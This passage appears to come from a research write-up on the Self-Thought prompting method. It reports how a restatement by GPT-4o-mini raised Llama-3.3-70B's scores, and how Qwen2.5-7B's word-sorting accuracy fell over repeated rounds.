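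In a variant for weaker models, the prompt also includes a restatement by GPT-4o-mini. This raised Llama-3.3-70B's average from 28% to 62%, compared with 44% when the model used only its own restatements. The researchers took GPT-4o-mini's restatement from a case in which GPT-4o-mini had corrected its answer, so this version includes outside help.

Further rounds could undo much of the benefit. Qwen2.5-7B's score on word sorting rose from 13.8% to 66.3% after one round of Self-Thought, then fell with every later round, to 35.0% after five. Self-Thought has no step that compares the new answer with the old one and keeps the better one.
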